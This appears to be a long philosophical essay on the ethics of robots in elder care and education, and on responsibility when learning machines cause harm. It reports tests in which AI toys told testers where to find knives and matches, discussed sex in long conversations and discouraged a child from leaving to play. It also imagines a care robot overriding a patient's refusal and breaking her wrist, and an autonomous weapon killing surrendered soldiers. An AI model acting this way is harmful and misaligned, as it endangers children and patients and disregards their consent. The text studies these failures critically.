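*In the hands of machines* (Sparrow and Sparrow, 2006) already focused on the loss of human contact. Sparrow and Sparrow accept that robots could in principle free staff to talk more with residents, but they don't expect care homes to use them that way. Staff accounted for 75 to 80% of operating costs in Australian high-care homes, so a manager who bought robots would want to employ fewer people. Frail people often have little company except whoever washes them or cleans the room, so even a robot vacuum cleaner could deprive a resident of her only conversation of the day.

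Some of their other doubts are now dated. In 2006 they pointed out that robots couldn't reliably navigate a house, and in *Robots in aged care* Robert Sparrow later conceded that progress may disprove any particular pessimistic claim about what robots can do. But the economic argument gets stronger as robots improve, because managers can replace more carers when robots can do more of their work.

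Moral competence would not remove this concern. Sharkey and Sharkey suggest that a companion robot could keep track of how long a resident had gone without speaking to anyone and alert human carers, but it couldn't make them come. The robot might even lead people to visit less. Sharkey and Sharkey imagine a family telling itself, "Don't worry about Granny, she's got the robot to talk to", and that excuse would be much more tempting if the robot were patient, honest and kind than if it were a toy.

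Losing contact could also damage people's health, though it is less certain how much. Sharkey and Sharkey cite a five-year study of 823 older people in Chicago, which found that lonelier people were more likely to develop Alzheimer's disease. Loneliness may contribute to dementia, but the early stages of dementia may also cause people to lose touch with their friends. Loneliness is bad in itself, whether or not it contributes to dementia.

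Competence would help much more with objectification, which the dementia researcher Tom Kitwood described as treating a person "as if they were a lump of dead matter". A robot that asks before lifting someone, says what it is about to do and stops when they object would treat them better than a rushed human who does none of this. Sparrow and Sparrow object, more subtly, that a robot can do what a person wants without giving her recognition. When a cleaner leaves a woman's photographs where they are because she told him to, another person has taken her wishes seriously, which would not be true if a robot left them there. This loss is real, but it isn't always what matters most. A woman who urgently needs the toilet may not mind whether a person recognises her wish to go, and Sharkey and Sharkey think some people might prefer a machine for such intimate help.

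A morally competent robot would knock on the bathroom door and wait for the person in its care to answer. That protects the person's privacy from the robot but not from a company that can look through its camera.

Liberty is a more difficult issue, because a robot that can foresee danger can also prevent people from doing as they like. Sharkey and Sharkey start with a robot that turns off a forgotten cooker, then consider one that gently restrains a woman from climbing on a chair. They fear that this progression leads to "authoritarian robotics". A competent robot could tell that a busy road is more dangerous than a wobbly chair, so it would interfere without good reason less often. But sensible people disagree about whether it should stop someone from climbing on the chair.

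Orpwood and colleagues achieved a successful compromise without a robot. They fitted out a flat for a man with dementia after recording his habits and consulting his daughter and care workers. The taps and cooker turned themselves off, but he could override them. If he went near the front door at night, he heard a recording of his daughter encouraging him to go back to bed, and if he went out anyway, the system alerted staff. Because the designers made the moral judgements beforehand, the case supports van Wynsberghe and Robbins, who prefer safe design to moral machines, at least when designers can study one person closely enough to predict his behaviour.

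Infantilisation depends partly on the robot and partly on whoever chose it. A morally competent robot would talk to a woman of eighty as an adult. It would also be honest about what it was, which would make its displays of feeling less deceptive. But it couldn't stop a care home from handing out robot dolls to keep residents quiet.

The last concern is about control. Sharkey and Sharkey ask how much control people should keep as their minds deteriorate, and who is responsible when a robot following their orders hurts someone. If a woman asked her robot to throw her off the balcony, a morally competent robot would refuse, while a merely obedient one would do it, but few real requests are so easy to decide. Moral competence could help a robot judge whether an order is safe and whether the person understands it, but it would not settle who ought to be in charge or who should pay for an injury.

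### What carers lose

All six concerns are mainly about the people who receive care. The philosopher Shannon Vallor has also asked how robots affect the people who would otherwise give it. In Vallor's account, as Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe describe it, people develop the skills of care and learn empathy by caring for others. A son who feeds his father every evening may learn to be patient with someone who can't hurry, and to accept help himself when he needs it. If a robot feeds the father instead, the son loses that chance to learn, even though his father still gets fed.

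Malle's proposal makes this worry more serious. Most people wouldn't leave a helpless parent with a machine they thought unsafe or callous, so distrust protects the practice of caring. A robot that deserved their trust would remove that protection, and the better it was at caring, the more care people could hand over to it with a clear conscience.

But caring doesn't always improve people. The United States has 53 million family carers, according to *Technology & the Dynamics of Care for Older People*, and research on long-term illness finds strain and conflict between patients and those who look after them. A daughter who has slept badly for a year while caring for her father may become less patient. Vallor accepts that robots could help carers to sustain good care, and a robot that looked after him at night might let her enjoy his company at breakfast.

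Sparrow and Sparrow note that most people who look after older relatives are women, usually wives and daughters. If caring develops moral character, husbands and sons have a reason to do a more equal share of it, but this benefit is a poor reason to refuse a robot to a woman who is exhausted.

### Sweets, a missed dose and a secret

Imagine an 81-year-old man who takes insulin for diabetes and lives alone with a robot that his daughter rents for him. At five o'clock he asks the robot to bring him the bag of toffees from the kitchen. At six he refuses his insulin, then asks the robot not to tell his daughter.

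He has a claim to run his own life, including eating badly at home and turning down treatment. He also has an interest in staying alive and keeping his sight, which years of high blood sugar can damage. He has asked for confidentiality, which people normally expect from someone who helps them with their medicine. His daughter has a claim too, since she worries about him and pays for the robot, but paying for a carer does not by itself entitle her to know everything he eats.

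A merely safe robot follows rules meant to prevent harm. It keeps sweets away from a diabetic, repeats the reminder about his insulin every ten minutes, and messages his daughter at half past six. This would keep his blood sugar down on most evenings, but it would also treat him like a naughty child. It could sometimes be dangerous, because people who take insulin can develop low blood sugar, especially if they haven't eaten enough, and the quickest remedy is sugar. If he asked for toffees because he felt shaky, the rule against sweets would keep him from the sugar he needed, and more insulin would make him worse.

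A competent robot therefore first finds out why he is asking, by checking his blood sugar and whether he seems confused. If his blood sugar is low, he was right to refuse the insulin, whatever his reasons. The robot then brings the toffees at once, withholds the insulin and calls for help if he doesn't recover quickly.

Suppose instead that his blood sugar is rather high and his mind is clear. The robot tells him the reading and what the toffees will do to it, and asks whether he would like a couple now and the rest another day. If he still wants the whole bag, the robot brings it and doesn't pretend that the shop had run out. It also asks why he doesn't want the insulin, and he says that he nearly fainted after last night's dose. His doctor ought to know this, so the robot offers to ring the surgery with him. If he still refuses the insulin, the robot doesn't inject him or nag him for the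 rest of the evening, but it asks to check his blood sugar again before bed.

Keeping the secret is the hardest part. The robot should not promise to keep it whatever happens, because he might become too ill to think. It can promise not to tell his daughter about the toffees or a single missed dose, and say exactly when it would tell someone, such as if he became confused or his blood sugar reached a level that his doctor had called an emergency. It would then ring a doctor first, since his daughter can't treat him.

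Suppose a daughter calls her father's care robot every evening to ask whether he has taken his insulin. The robot mustn't lie to her, but if it declines to answer only when he has missed a dose, she will guess that he missed it. Unless he has agreed that she may know, the robot can keep this secret honestly only by giving the same reply every evening, such as "You'd better ask him," even when he has taken his dose. The robot therefore has to settle its policy with both of them before there is anything to hide, because even good reasoning would come too late once she has asked.

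Two equally competent robots might still disagree. One might think that fetching the toffees would make it partly responsible for the harm, and tell the man to get them himself, which he may be unable to do. Another might think that refusing would deny him a freedom that healthier people have, just because his legs are weak. They could also disagree about how many doses in a row he can miss before they should call the doctor against his wishes. If he had dementia, they would have to weigh what he wants now against what he wanted during the forty years when he carefully took every dose. Human nurses disagree about all of this. Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe think some disagreements about good care are irreducible and should be left to the person who receives it, but that doesn't help when the dispute is about whether he can still decide.

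### What robot pets and real care homes can show

Nobody has tested a morally competent robot as a caretaker. Much of the evidence about care robots concerns artificial pets, such as Paro, a furry seal that moves its tail when someone strokes it, and Aibo, Sony's metallic dog. Sharkey and Sharkey describe research by Kanamori and colleagues in which older people became less lonely after regular sessions with an Aibo. Banks and colleagues compared three groups of residents in long-term care homes, who received visits from an Aibo, a living dog or neither. The Aibo reduced loneliness as much as the living dog did.

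Sharkey and Sharkey aren't impressed, because the robot was compared with a dull alternative. A prisoner in solitary confinement might also benefit from a robot, but would benefit far more from friendly company. They wanted a comparison with something like a visitor who held the person's hand and chatted. They also quote the director of a Japanese care home, who said that residents lost interest in a talking robot after about a month and that stuffed animals were more popular.

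In 2017 the Australian nursing researcher Wendy Moyle and her colleagues reported a trial of Paro, a robotic seal, involving 415 people with dementia in 28 care homes. The researchers randomly assigned each home to use Paro, to use a Paro with its robotic features switched off, or to continue as usual. Residents in the first two groups had a seal for 15 minutes, three times a week, for ten weeks. In video recordings, residents with Paro showed more pleasure and less agitation than those receiving usual care, although a standard questionnaire about agitation found no difference between the groups. Compared with the switched-off seal, Paro's only clear advantage was that people looked at it and talked to it more, so some of the comfort may come from having something soft to hold.

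These robots had little or no moral competence. Paro can detect that somebody is hitting it, but it can't recognize that hitting is wrong or that the person may be frightened. The trials show that a machine can comfort people without moral competence. They can't show whether a morally competent robot would comfort people more, and they give no reason to trust any robot to manage a patient's insulin.

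Robot pets don't necessarily reduce human contact. When Wada and Shibata filmed care home residents with Paro, a robotic seal, the residents talked to one another more. But Paro was an addition to the home and didn't replace a carer, so the finding doesn't show how replacing carers with robots would affect human contact.

The anthropologist James Wright watched a Japanese care home try out a lifting machine called Hug, the humanoid Pepper and the robot seal Paro. The staff soon put Hug into storage because moving it from room to room took too long. Pepper led exercise sessions, but residents joined in only if a carer stood beside it and copied its movements. Paro was popular, but one woman became so attached to it that she wouldn't eat or go to bed without it, and another resident kept trying to pull off its fur, so the staff had to supervise both residents. Wright found that the robots didn't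 save labour and that staff had to look after the robots too.

Wright studied only one home, and its robots were much simpler than the one in the toffee example. Moral competence might have helped with the woman who wouldn't eat, since a robot that understood what was happening could have encouraged her, but it would not have made Hug easier to push down a corridor. Wright's findings also complicate the prediction that robots will replace carers, because the home still needed its staff after the three robots arrived.

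### When the alternative is no care

Critics of robot carers often compare them with a good human carer, but many people don't have a good one. Van Wynsberghe, in *Designing robots with care*, points out that people need care at all hours and that some carers abuse their patients. *Care Robots, Crises of Capitalism, and the Limits of Human Caring* (2021) warns critics against idealising the human carer and argues that robots need not damage care.

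Sharkey and Sharkey retell a story from a British parliamentary report. A woman visited her husband in hospital and found him almost in tears because he had been asking for a urine bottle for an hour and a half. When she told the nurse, she was told not to worry, because they would have changed the sheets. A robot that fetched him a bottle would have spared him this and needed very little moral competence.

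Sparrow and Sparrow think that a choice between robot carers and no carers misrepresents the options. They propose a deliberative poll, in which a representative group of older people would question experts, including robot-makers and their critics, before voting. They would include more expensive human care and human care for fewer hours on the ballot. They expect the group to reject robots in most roles, but Sharkey and Sharkey's point about intimate tasks suggests they may be wrong.

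The choice between a robot and no carer is a false one for a minister setting next year's budget, who could fund more nurses and so can't use the shortage as an excuse. But a patient in a hospital bed can't hire a nurse, and if he wants a robot to bring him a bottle tonight, it would be cruel to refuse him one on the grounds that society should have sent a nurse.

A robot that nobody has tested with insulin may be the best carer available to a man who would otherwise have none. Even so, he would be right to rely on it only as far as he must.

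A robot wouldn't lose its temper and abuse a resident, and a morally competent one could refuse an order to tie her to her chair and report whoever gave it. But a robot without that competence would obey the order every time. If the manager is the abuser and also controls the robot's software, the resident may be worse off than with a bad nurse, because a robot can work around the clock.

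## Robots as educators

A six-year-old girl is less able to judge a robot teacher than a man of 81 is to judge his carer. He has had decades to learn how a carer ought to treat him, so he may recognise bad treatment even when he can't stop it. If the robot tells the girl that seven eights are 54, she won't notice, because she is only now learning her tables. She also learns norms from her teacher, such as whether people admit their mistakes and how they treat a child who is slow. If the robot mocks the slow child, she may conclude that this is normal, and then she has no standard by which to judge the robot. Her trust is therefore very poor evidence that the robot deserves it, so her parents and school have to judge the robot for her.

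### Tutors, peers and classroom teachers

Amanda Sharkey (2016), in *Should we welcome robot teachers?*, distinguishes classroom robots by their role. A robot classroom teacher takes charge of the class for at least a while. A companion or peer plays and learns alongside the children, and some companions seem to need the children's help. A telepresence robot lets a human teach remotely, and the human makes the moral decisions. Belpaeme, Kennedy and colleagues (2018), in *Social robots for education*, also review robot tutors, which teach one child or a small group, often in a single skill.

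A robot that listens to a boy read for fifteen minutes and corrects his mistakes needs little more moral competence than a pill dispenser, as long as a teacher is in the room to notice if he starts to cry. A robot that acts as a child's peer doesn't need authority either. Sharkey describes an experiment by Tanaka and Matsuzoe with 17 children aged three to six. Each child learned two English verbs from an adult and taught two others to a small robot that made mistakes. The children remembered the verbs they had taught the robot better than the ones the adult had taught them. The experiment was small, but it suggests that a robot can be useful because it seems to know less than the child.

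Saya, a humanoid robot that taught Japanese pupils about levers, could say "Be quiet!" with an angry face. But a human operator in a control room watched the class by camera and controlled the robot, so any pupil who went quiet was obeying the operator.

### How much children learn

Belpaeme, writing for the OECD, compares forms of tutoring by their effect size, d. The effect size is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual scores vary. Early robot tutors achieved a d of 0.70, human tutors 0.79, and tutoring software 0.76 in certain subjects. If scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.70 means that the average pupil in the higher-scoring group outscores about 76% of the other group.

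These effects are large, but they come from different sets of studies, so the small differences between them mean little and give a school no reason to expect more from a robot than from good tablet software. Belpaeme and colleagues attribute much of the robots' success to their physical presence, and say that robots have matched human tutors only on restricted tasks.

*The use of social robots in classrooms* (2021) reviewed 23 studies from 2000 to 2020 and found less encouraging results. Researchers could use robots in ordinary schools, but struggled to get them to interact with children for long without human help. The studies did not show that robots taught better than humans or other technology, and only occasionally examined ethics or safety. Newer robots that can discuss almost any subject might teach more, but studies of older robots can't establish that.

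Sharkey thinks the best reason to put a robot in a classroom is to give children something they would otherwise lack. For example, a boy might admit to a robot that he still doesn't understand fractions when he is too embarrassed to tell his teacher. He would be trusting the robot not to make him feel stupid, a modest kind of moral trust that a well-made tutor could deserve.

### Belief and conformity

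Sharkey cites Koenig and Sabbagh's finding that children are selective about whom they believe on a given topic, and she expects them to doubt a robot that can't answer questions outside its lesson. A language model removes this warning sign because it can answer almost any question fluently, even when it is wrong.

It is harder to find out what children think a robot feels. Sharkey describes a study in which Tanaka and colleagues put a robot called QRIO in a room with toddlers for 45 sessions over five months. QRIO giggled when the toddlers patted its head. They touched it more often than a teddy bear or a toy robot that didn't move, and the researchers claimed the toddlers came to treat it as a peer. But toddlers can't explain what they believe, and a toy that giggles may just be more fun to touch. A human operator also chose some of QRIO's behaviour.

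Robots can lead older children to give a wrong answer even when the right one is in plain view. *Children conform, adults resist* (Vollmer, Read and colleagues, 2018) repeated an experiment by the psychologist Solomon Asch in which participants said aloud which of three lines was as long as another line. Of the 60 adults, 20 did the task alone, 20 with three people who were in on the experiment, and 20 with three small humanoid robots. The people or robots answered first, and in 12 of the 18 rounds they all gave the same wrong answer. The people made the adults less accurate, but the robots had no detectable effect.

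The researchers then tested 43 children aged seven to nine, 21 of them alone and 22 with the robots. The robots made the children less accurate in the misleading rounds but not in the others, so the robots weren't just a distraction. In the misleading rounds, 74% of the children's wrong answers matched the robots'. Each round had two wrong lines, so children who chose between them at random would have matched the robots about half the time.

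The experiment had no group of children who heard wrong answers from other children, so it can't show whether robots influence a child more or less than classmates do. The children may also have been deferring to the adult running the session, who treated the robots as fellow participants. Vollmer and colleagues reply that real robots will also have owners, whose influence they could pass on. In Bielefeld University's *Children Put on by Robots* (2018), Vollmer also suggests that children may see such small robots as equals.

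Asch's task measures what people say in public, so some of the children may have known the right answer even when they gave the wrong one. That would not reassure a teacher much, because a child who goes along with a cruel joke takes part in it even if he privately disapproves. Real robots could also easily be wrong together, since three robots that run the same software will tend to make the same mistake. A child may take their agreement for three separate opinions.

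### Attachment and authority

Sharkey presents a dilemma about attachment to a robot classroom teacher. Drawing on Bergin and Bergin, she explains that children who are attached to their teacher feel secure enough to explore, and tend to adopt the teacher's values. Children who don't become attached to a robot teacher lose that security, while those who do may base their values and social skills on a machine.

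The first half of the dilemma is convincing for a robot that replaces the teacher, but it hardly matters for one that listens to a child read twice a week. The second half depends on what the robot is like. Children already copy teachers who are sarcastic or have favourites, and a patient, truthful robot might set a better example. But children may also believe that the robot is fond of them, and Sharkey worries that they will trust relationships less once they realise it would befriend any other child just as readily. A morally competent robot would be honest about this from the start, though a small child might not believe it.

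Sharkey also fears that children will get used to ordering a robot companion about, or learn that they can be cruel to a friend without consequences, because the robot won't notice. A morally competent robot would notice the cruelty, and could say that it doesn't play with people who hit it and then stop playing for a while, as another child would. However, a manufacturer may not want to sell a toy that refuses to play.

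A classroom teacher also has to know who is misbehaving. How loud a pupil is doesn't show this, since a quiet one may be sulking and a loud one may be helping the discussion, and either can change within a minute. Sharkey doubted that robots would soon be able to judge this. She also cited the philosopher Patricia Churchland's view that morality rests on the biology of attachment in mammals, as a reason to think they never would. But Churchland's theory is about how humans came to care about right and wrong, and it doesn't show that a machine couldn't learn to recognise a bully in some other way.

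Sharkey argues that engineering can also make a robot teacher unfair, in reply to people who hope a robot would be fairer than a teacher with a grudge. Speech recognition, for example, may work less well for children with strong regional accents. A robot without any prejudice might then mark a boy's correct answers wrong every day, which would be as bad for him as if a prejudiced teacher had done it.

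Authority over children also requires accountability. In Britain, teachers have a duty to look after pupils as a reasonable parent would, and Sharkey explains that this principle can also justify reasonable punishment. She thinks the law is unlikely to extend it to robots. She concludes that schools shouldn't aim for full robot teachers, that companion robots deserve a cautious welcome at best, and that telepresence is acceptable when it gives pupils a teacher they couldn't otherwise have. She accepts that much more capable robots might change these conclusions. But even if a robot could always tell which pupil had started a fight, a human with the authority to punish that pupil would be needed.

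### Toys that talk

Few children have a robot teacher, but parents can already buy toys that use language models to talk. A stuffed bear that only talks is barely a social robot. Still, such toys show what can happen when a company puts a language model in a friendly body and leaves it with a child.

Murray, Cross and colleagues (2025) bought four of these toys for *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, a report from the American consumer group U.S. PIRG Education Fund. They tested Kumma, a teddy bear; Grok, a stuffed rocket; and Miko 3, a small wheeled robot with a face on a screen. The fourth toy couldn't stay online long enough to test. The testers were adults who deliberately asked awkward questions, so the results show what the toys could say but don't measure how often children would hear it.

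Kumma told the testers where to find knives, pills and matches. It mostly avoided the subject of sex in short conversations, but in longer conversations of up to an hour it discussed sex in graphic detail and introduced new topics itself. Miko 3 said it would feel "very sad" if the tester went away. When a tester said she wanted to play with her friends, it started a nursery-rhyme video.

Kumma's maker changed the toy after a safety audit, according to The National (2025). In 2026 PIRG tested seven toys, and ConsumerAffairs' *These popular Christmas toys could put your kids at risk* reports that Kumma and Miko 3 had improved. But all seven revealed where to find some dangerous household objects, according to a PIRG associate in CBS News' *Maryland group shares annual "Trouble in Toyland" list ahead of holiday shopping*. Two of them, a panda and a rabbit, also discussed sex. Their safety filters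 became less reliable as conversations went on, according to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026).

Only some of these failures were failures of moral competence. Miko 3 sometimes misheard its own name as the title of a violent video game and started talking about the game, which was a speech recognition error. Kumma's answer about knives advised the tester to ask an adult, but in the same reply suggested looking in a kitchen drawer. That answer would be fine for an adult in a friend's kitchen, but not for a small child with a teddy bear. Working out which norms apply to a situation is part of moral competence, so this was a moral failure. The manufacturer was also at fault, because the bear ran by default on a model from OpenAI, which doesn't allow children under 13 to use its models.

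Kumma could steer conversations away from sex at first, and it failed mainly because it didn't do so consistently. OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations, and companion toys are meant for long conversations.

Miko 3 may have discouraged goodbyes for a different reason. A good companion would be glad that a child had friends to play with. But Miko 3 also rewarded children with "gems" for playing every day and suggested activities that required a paid subscription, so its maker had a reason to keep them talking. Murray and colleagues couldn't tell whether the company intended the nursery rhyme to do this. If it did, the toy was designed with a bad aim, and more social skill would only make it better at keeping a lonely child from going out.

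### Banning the companion

On 10 September 2026, California's governor signed SB 867, which forbids making or selling any toy that contains a companion chatbot. Mondaq's *California Enacts Five Children's Online Privacy Laws* says the restriction lasts until 2031. National Law Review's *California AI Toy Bill Brings Software Behavior Into Product Safety* quotes the law's definitions. A toy is a physical product for "use in play by children under 16", and a companion chatbot gives human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship over several conversations. Filters, parental controls and time limits don't make such a toy legal. New York lawmakers have also proposed a five-year moratorium.

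The law therefore forbids toys that can sustain a relationship, even if they are perfectly honest and kind, and might allow a rude toy that can't. A ban makes sense if the main danger is that children will become attached. The children's advocacy group Fairplay warned in 2025 that such toys create "false trust and friendship", as Michigan Public (2025) reports. If the main danger is that a toy will tell a child where the knives are, a required safety test would address it more directly. A robot tutor sold for lessons may fall outside the definition of a toy, but one marketed as a playmate that also teaches reading probably would not.

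A second California law, SB 1119, regulates companion chatbots for children without banning them. From July 2027, operators must have procedures for responding to children at risk of self-harm, and from 2029 the law requires yearly risk assessments and independent audits. In some cases operators must also tell parents that their child has threatened self-harm, according to the L.A. Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026). Parents can't test a companion thoroughly themselves, so the audits are closer to what they need.

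### The test and the classmate

Suppose a school gives a ten-year-old girl a robot tutor for mathematics. On Wednesday she asks it for the answers to Friday's test. When it refuses, she tells it that a classmate has been hurting her and begs it to keep this secret.

The tutor is right to refuse the student the answers. Giving them to her would be unfair to the rest of the class, and the test would no longer show her teacher what she needs help with. But a good tutor also offers to practise similar questions with her and asks why she wants the answers. She might say that she is afraid of failing, or that the classmate told her to get them and twisted her arm the last time she came back with nothing. In the second case, a tutor that had only recorded an attempt to cheat would have missed that she was being bullied.

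The robot tutor must not promise to keep the secret. The old man who refused his insulin could decide for himself which risks to take, but nobody should leave a ten-year-old to deal with this alone. The tutor should tell her she was right to speak up. It should ask what happened, whether she is injured and whether she feels safe now, without suggesting answers. Then it should explain that it has to tell an adult who can stop this, and give her some choice about how, such as telling her teacher herself with the tutor beside her.

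Since the tutor belongs to the school, it should tell her teacher, or whoever is responsible for protecting pupils there, on the same day. The school would normally then tell her parents. If her parents had rented the tutor for use at home, it should tell them first, unless she said that one of them was hurting her too. If she was injured or in danger, it should fetch the nearest safe adult. It should always keep trying until a human confirms that they know, because a message may go unread. It should also report what she said as her account, since the classmate is a child too and may tell a different story.

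Two competent tutors might disagree about whether to mention the test. Asking for answers isn't cheating, and reporting it could seem like a punishment for confiding. But if the classmate demanded them, the teacher needs to know. The tutor should probably include it, tell the girl it is doing so, and make clear that she never got the answers.

A school could settle most of this with rules, including whom the tutor should tell and how soon, but a rule for recognising the problem is much harder to write. An alarm for the word "hurt" would go off if she said that long division hurt her head, but would miss it if she said that a boy waits for her after school every day. Like the widow's companion, the tutor has to notice for itself that something is wrong, and it should ask another question when it isn't sure.

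A robot teacher should tell children on the first day what it will repeat to others. Sharkey describes a robot in a Japanese school that promised to tell children a secret if they spent time with it. A child who trades secrets with a robot will expect it to keep the ones she tells it.

### Can a robot teach morality?

The girl will learn something about morality from how the tutor treats her, even if the school bought it only to teach mathematics. The tutor refused to help her cheat, warned her what it was going to do and then did it. A robot could set this kind of example every day by taking turns, keeping small promises and apologising when it marks a correct answer wrong. Some children rarely see an adult apologise for a mistake like that. If children go along with robots when judging the length of lines, they may also copy the robots' manners.

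The case against robots as moral educators is that a moral teacher must live by what she teaches. When a teacher gives her lunch to a boy who forgot his, the class sees her go hungry to help him. A robot can say that sharing is good, but it never needs or wants food itself. This is close to Sparrow's point that the force of moral advice depends on the life of the person who gives it. *Robot teachers* (2015) goes further and argues that robots can't teach in any meaningful sense, and should serve only as educational tools.

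That is too sweeping, at least if teaching someone means helping them to learn. A robot can also live by some of what it teaches. A robot that tells children to keep their promises and keeps its own is not a hypocrite. And a teacher doesn't always have to live by her lesson, since a smoker can still explain why children shouldn't smoke. But children also need to see that someone with temptations like theirs can resist them, and a robot without temptations can't show them that.

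Parents may also object to what a robot teaches. Murray and colleagues asked Miko 3, set for a five-year-old, whether the Bible really happened, and it called the book "a mix of history and imagination". Some parents would agree with that answer, and others would be furious. A human teacher who says this influences one class, but a popular robot could say it in a million homes. The robot would do better to explain that people disagree and suggest that the child ask her parents, while staying firm on matters such as not hitting people.

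Conformity is another problem. A boy who stops teasing his sister because three robots disapprove may start again when they leave the room. He needs to understand why it hurts her, and a robot peer might help by letting him do the explaining. For example, it could ask him whether it was fair for it to go first every time, and he would have to give a reason. The children in Tanaka and Matsuzoe's study remembered the verbs they taught to a robot, though teaching a robot about fairness may not work the same way. A robot could also help him practise an apology, but he would still have to apologise to his sister, who might not forgive him.

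## Who is responsible for what a robot does

If a boy hurts his sister, he can apologise and his parents can punish him. It is harder to say who should answer for a robot. Suppose the lifting robot is alone on the ward at night, and the patient in the wet bed shouts at it not to move her. The robot decides that she is only confused and lifts her anyway, and she breaks her wrist in the struggle. No programmer told it to lift this woman, the manager was at home asleep, and the robot has no money or career to lose.

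A responsibility gap occurs when a machine chooses a harmful act that nobody could foresee or control, so no one can fairly be held responsible for the harm. Such gaps are a particular problem for Malle because he wants robots that choose for themselves, and those robots might create them.

### The responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, begins with ordinary machines. If a man burns down his house with a normal candle, he is responsible, but if the candle explodes, its manufacturer is. Instructions, even unwritten ones, tell the user what a product will do. They give him control over it, and responsibility comes with the control. Matthias thinks this arrangement fails for machines that learn:

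1. We can fairly hold a person responsible for what a machine does only if she has enough control over it. She must know the relevant facts and be able to choose between alternatives.
2. A machine that keeps learning while it works changes its own rules, so neither its maker nor its user can predict exactly what it will do.
3. Often nobody can supervise the machine, because it works too fast or because a human expert would cost too much.
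4. Therefore, for some of the harm such machines do, nobody has enough control for us to hold them responsible fairly.

Matthias adds that society can't avoid the problem by banning these machines, because it can't do without them. One of his examples is a future version of the robot dog Aibo that can change how it walks. It learns that galloping uses less battery power, and gallops into a small child. The manufacturer didn't program it to gallop, and the parents only switched it on.

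The example also shows what is wrong with the argument. Even if nobody could have predicted the galloping, anyone could have predicted that a robot that experiments with its gait around small children might knock one over. The manufacturer could have limited its speed. Matthias accepts that people can make statistical predictions about a learning machine, but he dismisses them because they don't guarantee that it will work without error. But we hold people responsible for taking risks. A man who lets an aggressive dog loose in a playground is responsible if it bites a child, even though he didn't know which child it would bite, or whether it would bite one at all.

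That leaves harms that nobody could have predicted even in general terms, and harms that happened although everyone took sensible precautions. We could treat these as accidents. Matthias describes a technician who loses a remotely controlled vehicle on Mars because of a sandstorm and the radio delay, and says society bears such losses without blaming anyone. Unlike a sandstorm, though, the robot on the ward made a decision when it weighed up what the woman said and overruled her.

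In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) makes a similar argument about deliberate choices. He imagines an autonomous weapon that bombs soldiers who have laid down their arms, perhaps because it calculates that guarding them would take too many resources. Sparrow holds that it is wrong to use a weapon in war unless someone can justly be held responsible for the deaths it causes, and he argues that no one can be in this case. The programmers may have warned the buyers of the risk, and they don't control what the machine has learned any more than parents control their grown-up children. The commanding officer sent the weapon into battle but didn't choose its target. The machine can't be responsible unless it can be punished, and it can't be punished if it doesn't suffer. Sparrow concludes that using such weapons would be unethical.

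Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who are independent enough that their commanders don't fully control them but too young to be responsible for what they do. The comparison may weaken his argument, because an officer who gives a ten-year-old a gun seems more responsible for what the child does with it, since the child can't be. Sparrow replies that this would hold officers responsible for things they could not control. But a hospital director who leaves a robot alone with confused patients does control whether a nurse is there, so she can be held responsible for that decision even if she couldn't have predicted what the robot would do.

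### Blame that changes behaviour

Malle offers a different way to hold a robot responsible. In his view, people use blame to regulate one another's behaviour, and this usually works because humans dislike criticism and fear rejection. A robot could respond to blame without feeling hurt or afraid, as long as it understood the critic's reasons and took them into account in its next choice. Malle thinks this could work much faster than a lawsuit, and that people would stop treating a robot as a partner if it didn't respond to criticism.

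On the ward, the head nurse could tell the robot the next morning that a confused patient can still refuse to be lifted, and that it should have stopped, talked to the patient and tried again later. If the robot understands this, it will treat the next patient better. Its manufacturer could also pass the lesson on to every robot of the same model, but a mistaken lesson would spread just as easily, so somebody would have to check it first. If the robot lifted the woman because its microphone missed the word "no", criticism wouldn't help, and the microphone would need to be replaced.

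Some sceptics think that a robot can't make a reasoned choice without free will, by which they mean a will not determined by earlier causes. Malle replies that most people take free will to mean only the ability to choose and to act on the choice without too many obstacles. A robot that uses what it knows to pursue its goals has that ability. What most people mean by free will can't prove that anyone deserves blame, but Malle's account of blame doesn't depend on free will in the sceptics' sense. This is because criticism can improve a robot whose behaviour has earlier causes, as long as the criticism becomes one of them.

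Blame can be useful without being deserved. Scolding a puppy for chewing shoes may stop it from doing so again, even though the puppy did nothing morally wrong. With people, the difference between useful and deserved blame matters a great deal because unfair blame hurts them. If a robot can't be hurt, it suffers no injustice when people blame it unfairly. But blaming the robot may be unjust to a patient if people focus on correcting it and nobody asks why it was alone on the ward.

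### What correction leaves undone

The woman with the broken wrist may be glad that the robot won't treat anyone else this way. She will probably also want an explanation, somebody to pay for her treatment, and perhaps somebody to punish.

A morally competent robot could help explain what happened. Matthias notes that calling a person responsible sometimes just means that she should be able to explain her intentions and beliefs. A robot with a reliable record of its reasoning could do this better than a nurse who was afraid of losing his job. But the robot could explain only why it lifted the patient, so the director would have to explain why the hospital had no nurse on duty.

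When a robot injures someone, other people can compensate her even though the robot can't. Danaher, in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*, explains that the law often requires an injured person to show that the defendant could reasonably have foreseen the injury, which may be impossible when a machine has learned something unexpected. Legislators can remove this obstacle by imposing strict liability, which makes a company pay whether or not it was careless, or vicarious liability, which makes one party pay for what another did. They could also set up an insurance fund for the victims of robots.

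Danaher thinks it will be much harder to satisfy people's desire for punishment. He cites psychological research suggesting that people who have been wronged look for a culprit and want him to suffer in proportion to his guilt. As robots do more work, they will cause more harm. But robots lack the mental capacities that guilt requires, and their makers may not have intended the harm or been reckless about it. A large team may also have built the robot, so each member deserves only a small share of any blame. People will then want to punish someone when nobody deserves it, which Danaher calls a retribution gap.

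Punishing the robot wouldn't close this gap. Sparrow considers docking a machine's wages, locking it up, giving it electric shocks and destroying it, but denies that any of these would be a punishment unless the machine suffered. Destroying the robot might still satisfy the woman's son. But if the robot had already learned to respect a refusal, and nobody had copied what it learned, destroying it in retribution would erase that learning and defeat the purpose that Malle gives to blame.

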